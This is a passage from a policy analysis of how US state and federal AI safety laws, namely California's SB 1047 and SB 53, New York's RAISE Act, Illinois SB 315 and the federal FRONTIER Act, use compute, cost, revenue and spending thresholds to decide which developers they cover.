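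Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, went further and questioned whether a model's size and cost indicate how dangerous it is. He warned that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large system performed them.

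In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the criticism while the legislature could still change the text. The two complaints are compatible, since a proxy can miss some cases it should cover while including others it shouldn't. But they call for different amendments, neither of which Newsom proposed.

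Other supporters didn't believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely, noting that Newsom had worried in the preceding weeks about a "chilling effect" on small developers. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, defended separate rules for the most expensive models, partly because they help start-ups enter the market. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for company-based triggers, was the only person thezvi found who thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere.

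Whatever Newsom's motives, evidence since 2024 has strengthened his narrower point that a cheaper model can be more dangerous than a more expensive one, as the cases of GPT-5 and Magic suggest. This supports adding another criterion for coverage, like the performance clause that Wiener had removed, but it is a poor argument for having no law, because covering dangerous large models is no less useful if the law misses some dangerous small ones.

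Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* agrees with Newsom on the separate complaint about use, arguing that Wiener should have regulated AI systems, meaning finished products, instead of the models inside them. thezvi answers that people can turn a general model to almost any purpose once it is available, so rules on particular uses come too late to prevent a catastrophe. If that is right, a trigger has to apply to the model before release, when developers know its cost but not yet how people will use it.

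A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and does not test whether any individual model is dangerous, so he did not treat a size threshold as reason enough to reject a bill. He may have signed SB 53 because its duties are lighter than SB 1047's.

### New York's version and the $5 million figure

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and it used cost in three places. According to the text both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of two things:

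- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million

The duties then fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Before releasing a frontier model, it had to adopt and publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

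Law firms disagree about which part of the RAISE bill contains the $5 million figure. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts it in the developer test, as a minimum for spending on a single model. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) put it in the distillation clause, and the text of the bill supports that reading.

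The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft. The New York State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Gounardes introduced in March 2025, had the $5 million in the developer test and no minimum in the distillation clause. Legislators moved the figure to the distillation clause before passage. Cooley also attributes an annual audit and whistleblower protections to the original law, but both were in the March draft and not in the version that passed. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* also describes an audit requirement, and it says the governor signed the "A" print of the Assembly bill. The 2026 amendment shows that the "B" print became law, because it repeals the article "as proposed in" the "B" prints of both houses' bills, which have the $5 million in the distillation clause.

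### What "compute cost" leaves out

The RAISE Act defined compute cost as the cost of the computing used in a model's final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began. The March draft had referred to computing used "in training a model". The narrower wording excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, and it leaves some doubt about whether several rounds of reinforcement learning after pretraining count as part of the "final training run". If they don't, the cost test would leave out much of the spending that replaces pretraining if pretraining stalls.

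DeepSeek's V3 model shows how small a compute-cost figure can be. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips. The famous $5.6 million is therefore the cost of one successful run at an assumed rental price, which is very close to what the original RAISE Act meant by compute cost.

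The figure is still a useful check on the formula. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, not far from the $140 million in the H100 example. DeepSeek's run was cheap mostly because it used only about a thirtieth of the operations in the American threshold.

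A developer that bought its chips would need about 32,500 H100s to finish 70 million chip-hours in 90 days. At an illustrative $30,000 each, these would cost nearly $1 billion, seven times the rental figure. The developer could use the chips again, so charging the full amount to one model would also be wrong. The model's share of the cost would depend on how many years and projects the accountants spread it over. Market rent avoids this problem, which is a good reason for both bills to have used it.

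In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI made a fuller estimate of training costs by spreading the hardware's purchase price over its useful life and adding energy. They found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027, and the rental formula already gives $700 million for Grok 4 in 2025, excluding staff. When they included research staff for a few well-known models, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total. These estimates describe an earlier period, but a test that counts only the computing for the final run may leave out up to half of what a model costs to develop, even before counting abandoned projects. Some of the US federal bills count total development spending instead.

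### Whom the distillation clause would have reached

The distillation clause was the only part of either bill that could cover a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations. At $2 an H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could apply at roughly a thirtieth of the main compute threshold. Lapowsky (2025) reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* that the clause was meant to keep under New York's rules companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models by distillation.

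The original RAISE Act would probably not have covered DeepSeek when it released V3. A distilled model that cost $5.6 million to train could count as a frontier model, but its developer would have had no duties until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million. A company that trained only models at that price would have had to train 18 of them. The distilled model also counted only if the stronger model it learned from was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI places above that level, came out two months after V3, so any model DeepSeek had learned from by then was probably too small to qualify.

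Distillation would also have been hard to prove. The bill's definition covered only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the right output, and required the smaller model to end up with similar or equivalent capabilities. A regulator would have had to show where a developer's training data came from, and a foreign company that had used another firm's outputs without permission would have had strong reason to hide their source.

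The clause would have made more difference to companies that were already large developers. A leading company that spent $10 million distilling its flagship model into a smaller, cheaper one would have had to meet the same safety protocol requirement for both. Without the clause, the law would not have covered the smaller model, however much of the flagship's ability it kept.

### Why New York dropped both tests

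Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. New York governors do this through "chapter amendments", changes that lawmakers agree to make in return for the governor's signature (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. By its own terms, the original act took effect 90 days after the December signing, so its cost test was in force for about a week.

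The new text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), defines a frontier model solely by whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A distilled model qualifies only if its own training exceeds that threshold.

Hochul justified the rewrite as a whole in her approval memo, writing that the original act would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The changes she then listed were standardized safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office to receive them. The passages that law firms have quoted from the memo do not mention the cost test or distillation, and the amendment's legislative findings give no reason for removing either.

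Both tests probably disappeared because New York adopted California's definitions in full. Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that Hochul had proposed replacing the entire act with the language of SB 53, almost word for word. AI companies and start-ups had been asking for something close to that, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After the signing, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". If this explanation is right, the removal is not evidence that New York officials had studied the cost test and found it inadequate.

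Explanations based on political pressure are weaker. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought attack ads from an industry-funded campaign group had frightened Hochul, but called this view a gut reaction. Hochul's spokesperson said donations do not influence her decisions. Another source complained that dropping the distillation clause had "let China off the hook", but this overstates what the clause would have done.

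The rewrite both widened and narrowed the law. A developer that trains a model with 10^26 operations for $80 million now has the basic duties, whereas the original act would have left it out. Kilpatrick estimated that the original's spending tests would plausibly have reached fewer than ten developers worldwide, and according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), both versions cover the most advanced developers. But the main safety duties now apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes a company that has spent heavily on a powerful model but has not yet earned much from it. The original act would have applied those duties to such a company.

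## The $500 million revenue tier in SB 53 and the laws that copied it

In 2026, New York adopted the revenue figure from California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under SB 53, a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

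### How the two levels work

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, contains definitions that build on one another. To be covered, a model must be a foundation model, which means it is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only predicts protein shapes would not qualify, however much computation was used to train it.

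Once a foundation model's training passes 10^26 operations, its developer's level depends on the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A large company therefore cannot avoid the upper level by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

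| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a frontier model | Publish a contact route, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
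| Internal use of frontier models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead about compliance with the framework |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not retaliate | Provide an anonymous internal channel |

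According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute and revenue thresholds. For example, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to publish the languages its new model supports, but it does not have to say whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

Civil penalties may also apply only to large frontier developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for those developers. Under that description, a smaller developer that concealed a serious incident would break the law without risking the fine.

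### A lasting status, with duties that depend on the model

The act applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no date when that coverage ends. A company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and only smaller models since is still a frontier developer. But whether it meets the revenue threshold can change each year with its sales.

The lasting status has limited effect because nearly all the duties concern particular frontier models. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later it finds a better method and trains a more capable model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations. The company is still a large frontier developer, but its safety framework does not have to cover the new model, and it can release the model without a transparency report. Because the model is below the threshold, the company is also "encouraged, but not required"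 to report serious incidents involving it.

Suppose the company instead improves its old model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The compute count includes that original training run, so every further round of reinforcement learning produces another frontier model. During a pretraining stall, SB 53 would keep covering developers that continued to build on a very large base model, but could stop covering those that switched to a smaller and more efficient one.

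An earlier draft did not have this gap. The same committee's analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* for a hearing on July 16, 2025 describes a version that made a company a "large developer" after a single training run above 10^26 operations, then applied the duties to its foundation models generally. The company could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but had to explain publicly how it decided. In September, legislators limited the bill to models above the compute threshold. If pretraining stalls, this change probably matters more than any change they made to the revenue figure, because under the July version a developer could not have escaped the law's duties simply by training its next model more efficiently.

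### From no revenue test to $500 million

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test. According to one of its findings, none was needed because a threshold of 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". That version also let the state's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027.

A week later, Senator Wiener agreed to amendments that struck this finding and required a large developer to also have more than $100 million in annual revenue. According to the July analysis, the changes were meant to avoid burdening smaller start-ups and to address the warning by Bommasani and colleagues that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had used it nine days earlier in its own transparency proposal.

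The revenue test addresses the concern about start-ups but does little to address the one about compute, because a company's revenue shows whether it can afford the paperwork but is a poor guide to whether its model needs closer scrutiny. Revenue is also the kind of general measure of company size that Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against.

Amendments of September 5 raised the figure to $500 million and created the two levels. For a developer that had already passed 10^26 operations, the successive versions worked out as follows:

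| Annual revenue | July 8 text | With the $100 million test | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September changes reduced the duties of mid-sized companies while restoring some for the smallest. According to the September analysis, the two levels were meant to put stricter transparency duties on better-resourced developers while holding every frontier developer to a minimum. The analysis includes no calculation for the $500 million figure. It lists the increase among several changes made "[t]o address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030 and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The figure therefore looks negotiated, and there is no sign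 that anyone had estimated the size at which developers become dangerous.

The attorney general's power to change the definition also disappeared. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definition every year and advises the legislature, which has to pass a new law to change it.

### The same test in New York and Illinois

New York's amended act, with the same $500 million test, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

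Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the law's definition matches California's. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the law as part of an effort by states to build a national framework without federal legislation.

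The laws that share this test do not impose identical duties. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that Illinois requires independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices every year, a kind of requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53. An annual audit costs much more than publishing a document. If only large developers must be audited, crossing the $500 million threshold matters more in Illinois than in California.

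Because three states use the same test, companies need to work out their status only once. But if one state changes its definition, the others don't have to follow, and the Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further. More states may also join. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks.

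### Companies that the revenue test fits badly

A laboratory can have a lot of money but no revenue, because investment does not count as revenue. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, seven times the threshold for a frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that September before it had a product. If a company with that much funding and no revenue trained a frontier model, it would have only the basic duties.

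Even those duties would have little effect on a developer that releases no models. It would have no transparency report to publish, because developers publish one when they release a model. It would still have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. But only large developers must tell the state about risks from internal use. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own AI research could have no sales for that reason, and California would receive no risk assessments from it. This seems to be the most serious gap in the revenue test, since the committee argued that the worst risks may appear well before release.

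Corporate groups are easier to deal with. xAI, the developer of Grok 3, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet, and the affiliate rule adds those sales to xAI's. xAI may have passed $500 million without them, because it had already merged with the social network X in March 2025.

The merger makes it unclear whose revenue counts in 2026, because the test uses revenue from 2025, when SpaceX and xAI were separate companies. The act could mean the past revenue of all current affiliates, which seems the more natural reading, or only of those that were affiliates at the time. The answer may not matter for these two companies, since they were already affiliates before the merger if Elon Musk legally controlled both. But the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces from the California code do not say how much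 ownership or influence amounts to control.

A cloud company that invests billions in a laboratory without gaining control of it is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count toward the $500 million threshold. A laboratory with powerful backers can therefore count as small.

A fast-growing developer may not move to the upper tier until up to a year after its revenue passes $500 million. For example, a frontier developer with revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until the end of 2027, even if it passed $500 million that February. It would move to the upper tier on January 1, 2028.

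Anthropic's early growth shows that this can happen to a leading company. Anthropic has said that its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by that August. Its actual sales in 2024 were much lower than $1 billion because its annualized revenue was far smaller when that year began. If annualized revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024, roughly the growth its chief executive has described, sales that year came to about $390 million.

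Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Anthropic would then have stayed in the lower tier all year while releasing some of the most capable models in the world. Under the $100 million threshold in the July draft, it would have been a large developer. The problem never arose because the act took effect in 2026 and used revenue from 2025. It could affect the next company that grows this quickly, which could release several generations of models in the year before the higher tier applies to it.

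The state does not publish a list of covered companies, so developers work out their own status. The closest thing to a list in the legislative record is Anthropic's letter of support, reproduced in the September analysis. In it, Anthropic says the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic" and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety practices. The letter is good evidence of whom supporters had in mind, but it does not establish that each company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

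### The case for revenue

Companies already calculate their revenue for tax authorities, lenders and investors. A developer that understated it to avoid SB 53 would have to give investors a different figure or mislead them too. Large companies usually have outside auditors who check their revenue, but very few people can check how many operations a training run took. By January, a company also has a good idea of its revenue for the previous year.

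If pretraining stalls, the main advantage of a revenue test is that revenue does not depend on how a developer trained its models, so moving computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning does not change it. Revenue may also partly reflect inference, which does not count toward the 10^26 threshold, because customers usually pay more to run a model for longer on hard problems.

Supporters also argued that company size has some connection with risk. Anthropic's letter called smaller companies "less likely to develop powerful models" and said they should not bear unnecessary burdens. This is surely true of companies in general, but it is a weaker argument for the revenue tier, which applies only to companies that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Among those companies, revenue is little further guide to what a model can do.

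The better defence of the revenue tier is that a company with $500 million in sales can easily pay a few people to write a safety framework and assess risks, while the same work might occupy a noticeable share of a start-up's staff.

### The case against it

In the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argue that SB 53 should regulate based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cite DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also write that the bill covers models only if the developer has at least $500 million in revenue, but this claim overlooks the bill's basic duties for developers below that threshold.

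DeepSeek is a weaker example against the revenue tier than it seems, because V3's training compute was so far below 10^26 operations that SB 53 would not have covered it even without the tier. The objection is sound for developers that train models above 10^26 operations and have less than $500 million in revenue. There are probably few of these at present, because a run of that size costs around $140 million on rented H100s, and few companies with modest sales can pay for one without large investors.

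More developers with revenue below $500 million will train models with over 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper and start-ups can afford such a run. Whether the revenue tier then does harm depends on how capable a model that much compute can produce. If a start-up's model is several years behind the best, exempting it from the heavier duties is what the legislature intended, but if better methods make it as capable as the leading models, the revenue tier will leave the state unaware of a dangerous developer. The legislature foresaw this in SB 53's findings, which say that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may require further legislation.

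Revenue can also be hard to measure. Many AI companies are private and do not publish their accounts, so outsiders often have only press reports to rely on. SB 53 also leaves "annual gross revenues" undefined. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud company that keeps $150 million. Depending on the contract and the accounting rules, the laboratory's revenue could be $600 million, which would make it a large developer, or $450 million, which would not. The difference would matter only for companies near the threshold, and most leading developers are unlikely to stay near it for long.

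The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money, so the revenue test will gradually cover smaller companies. A training-cost test, by contrast, covers fewer models as chip prices fall.

The largest weakness is that the revenue test applies only to developers that already meet the compute test. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and greatly improved by inference would not count as a frontier developer and would have no obligations under SB 53. The act therefore makes little use of revenue, one of the few measures that would keep working if pretraining stalled.

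### Whether California will change the test

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to make its first recommendation by January 1, 2027 on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments on all three until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The State of California's official entry for the review, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report as of August 2026.

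The act gives the department a purpose for each definition, and "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is an incomplete test even for this purpose, because a laboratory with $1 billion from investors but little revenue is well-resourced in any ordinary sense. The department could recommend counting investment or spending as well, without settling which models are dangerous.

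Other instructions to the department favour keeping revenue. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Revenue meets the first two criteria well, and the third reasonably well when a company publishes its accounts. A capability test would do badly on all three for now. The department must also align its definition with any in federal law, so far as that fits the act's purposes.

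*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, by having developers disclose what they know and letting the state verify it. On that view, the state loses information as well as control when it leaves a developer out. The lower tier is then hard to justify for a well-funded laboratory, because that tier produces almost no evidence about risk.

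The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument is also relevant to which developers a law should cover, though it doesn't settle that question. Publishing a safety framework is fairly cheap, and according to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. The low cost weakens the case for exempting a company that has spent $140 million on a training run.

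California may be moving toward more expensive duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of November 18, proposes independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, an emergency power to shut models down, and baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Read literally, those standards would apply regardless of company size, though it is hard to imagine a two-person start-up paying for independent testing at every stage. If the legislature adopts the heavier duties, it will have more reason to exempt small companies, but any dangerous developer that a revenue test misses will then avoid more than a publishing requirement.

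## Development-spending tests in US federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal AI law with the same $500 million revenue figure as California's law. Seven weeks later they introduced a bill that relied mostly on how much a company spends on developing AI. A laboratory can spend heavily before it sells anything, and it keeps spending when it shifts its effort from pretraining to other work. As of early December 2026, neither the draft, the bill, nor the rival proposals that followed had become law.

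### From revenue to spending

The June text was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and most of the states' other definitions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists revenue of more than $500 million as the test for a large frontier developer, and the news site ArcaMax reports that this meant gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

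Unlike the state laws, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A laboratory without sales would have had no duties under the draft, not even the basic ones that California imposes, however large a model it trained.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its number as H.R. 9925. The two texts set these size tests:

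| Level | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million | Model above 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and development spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months |
| Very large frontier developer | No such level | Revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months |

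The $50 million revenue test now applies only at the higher level of duties, so a laboratory with a frontier model and no sales has the basic duties. The test also became much easier to meet, since $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. Few companies that have spent $1 billion on AI will have sold less than that, unless they chose not to sell anything, so in most cases the spending test determines which companies count as large.

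That test can also exclude companies that California counts as large developers. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in annual sales that had spent only $700 million on AI development over three years would have just the basic duties under the FRONTIER Act.

The sponsors said publicly that the change was meant to protect small companies. In a release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said that it focused on the handful of companies building the most powerful models, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". Supporters of SB 1047's cost test and SB 53's revenue test gave much the same reason. Franklin could prefer a spending test without believing that pretraining would stall, so the test's usefulness in a stall may be accidental.

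### The monthly check

California's test covers one calendar year, so up to a year can pass before a fast-growing company takes on the heavier duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the preceding 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of every month.

Suppose a frontier developer with enough revenue starts spending $50 million a month in January 2027. By the end of August 2028 it has spent $1 billion, so it becomes a large frontier developer on September 1. Once the bill's first-year grace period has passed, the developer has 90 days to publish a safety framework, arrange an audit and register, so its deadline is November 30.

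The long window also keeps a company in the higher level after it cuts its spending. If the same developer reduced its spending to $10 million a month from September 2028, its 36-month total would not fall below $1 billion until June 2030. It would stay under the heavier duties for almost two more years, even if it spent less because it had found a cheaper way to make progress.

California's test, had it existed, would have left Anthropic in the lower level throughout 2025, while the FRONTIER Act's size test would have classed it as large from the start of that year at the latest. By then Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others, and had almost certainly spent more than $1 billion on development.

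### What each level owes

Each level adds to the duties of the one below it.

| Level | Duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Large | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register, name major owners and pay a fee; send summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months |
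| Very large | Retain a government-licensed organization to assess continually whether the company's precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit. In the bill's assessment, the licensed organization judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Only developers that have spent $10 billion in three years and earned more than $5 billion are subject to this assessment.

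The bill would fix a few weaknesses of SB 53. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to frontier developers of every size. The Commerce Department would also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders could see which companies had accepted that the test covered them and ask about any that were missing.

A smaller developer's report may still contain little about danger. It must include assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers are required to have a framework.

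According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, a provision aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal test missed a dangerous company, a state could not have responded with its own frontier-safety law.

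### What counts as development spending

The bill's term "AI-related development expenditures" covers amounts paid or incurred that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". These amounts count whether the company expenses them immediately or writes them off over several years.

This definition is far broader than the compute cost in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which covered the chips for a training run. It includes salaries, purchased data, failed runs and the many experiments before a final run. It also refers to "artificial intelligence" rather than frontier models, and the bill borrows a broad definition of that term from an earlier federal law, so a company's spending on self-driving cars or film recommendations would seem to count too. This breadth would be a serious flaw in a standalone test, but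 here it can only affect companies that have already trained a frontier model.

The word "attributable" in the definition is hard to apply. A company might buy $2 billion worth of chips and use them both to train models and to serve customers. If 40 percent of the use is for development, $800 million counts toward the threshold. At 60 percent, $1.2 billion counts, and that purchase alone makes the company a large developer. The split may change every week, and the company may not know what it will be when it buys the chips.

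The same problem arises with engineers who work on both a model and the products built on it, and with a security team that guards model weights along with everything else. It is also unclear how to treat pay in company shares. AI laboratories use a lot of it, and accountants record it as an expense even though no cash is spent.

The bill seems to count a purchase when the company makes it, so the purchase drops out of the total 36 months later. A developer that bought all its chips in 2026 could still be training on them in 2030, when only its more recent spending, such as staff and electricity, would count. A competitor that rented the same chips would keep adding the rent to its total every month.

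The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, the most ordinary case, so it may be a drafting error.

None of this would matter much for the largest companies, which are far above $1 billion however they divide their costs. American companies have long separated research costs from other costs to claim the federal research tax credit, and have long disputed the results with the tax authorities. A company near the threshold would therefore have both the experience and a reason to dispute how its costs are classified.

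Because the definition includes spending on security and evaluation, a developer just below the $1 billion threshold could cross it by spending more on safety. This effect is probably small, and excluding those costs would be worse because companies could then relabel ordinary development work as safety research.

### How the test behaves when pretraining stalls

Suppose a developer spends $600 million a year on pretraining and $400 million on all its other AI development. If it moves $300 million from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its development spending is still $1 billion, but its count of training operations might fall sharply, because reinforcement learning can cost more per operation. The developer has to pay people to write tasks and check answers, and chips often run less efficiently while a model generates its attempts.

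The spending test also counts work that a training-compute total leaves out. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at three companies, which suggests that the amount of such work is large. If a company used money saved on pretraining to run thousands of small experiments in search of a better method, its spending would still suggest that it was trying hard to build more capable AI.

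The spending half of the test covers only some inference. A developer that runs its models to generate training data or do AI research is plausibly spending on development. Running them for customers doesn't count as development, even if the extra computation makes the models far more capable. The revenue half may capture some of that growth in capability, since customers pay for it.

Spending tests can miss efficient developers, which is their main weakness. A company that spends $300 million a year reaches only $900 million in three years and stays below the threshold, however capable its models are. Distillation and published research make this more likely because they let a company learn from others' work without paying for it. Spending measures effort rather than results, which can differ widely between companies that spend the same amount.

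The other obvious gap is a laboratory without sales. It could spend $20 billion in three years, and the bill would still not class it as large until its revenue passed $50 million. The bill does not define gross revenue, so interest might count. If it did, a laboratory holding $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent would pass $50 million in 15 months without selling anything. Accountants normally separate interest on spare cash from sales, so this reading is a weak basis for covering such a company.

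The revenue requirement seems to add little. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a safety framework and an audit. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model was used only inside the company. But only large developers would have to report regularly on internal use, so the government would have little information for deciding whether to suspend work at a developer without sales.

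The compute threshold further limits the spending test. A company that spent $5 billion on development and trained nothing above 9 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer, so its spending would have no legal effect. As in SB 53, the duties also apply only to frontier models, so a large developer's safety framework would not have to cover a smaller, more efficient successor.

Under the July bill, officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but they could not lower them. If dangerous models later took less compute or money to build, only Congress could extend the law to their developers.

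### The case for regulating companies

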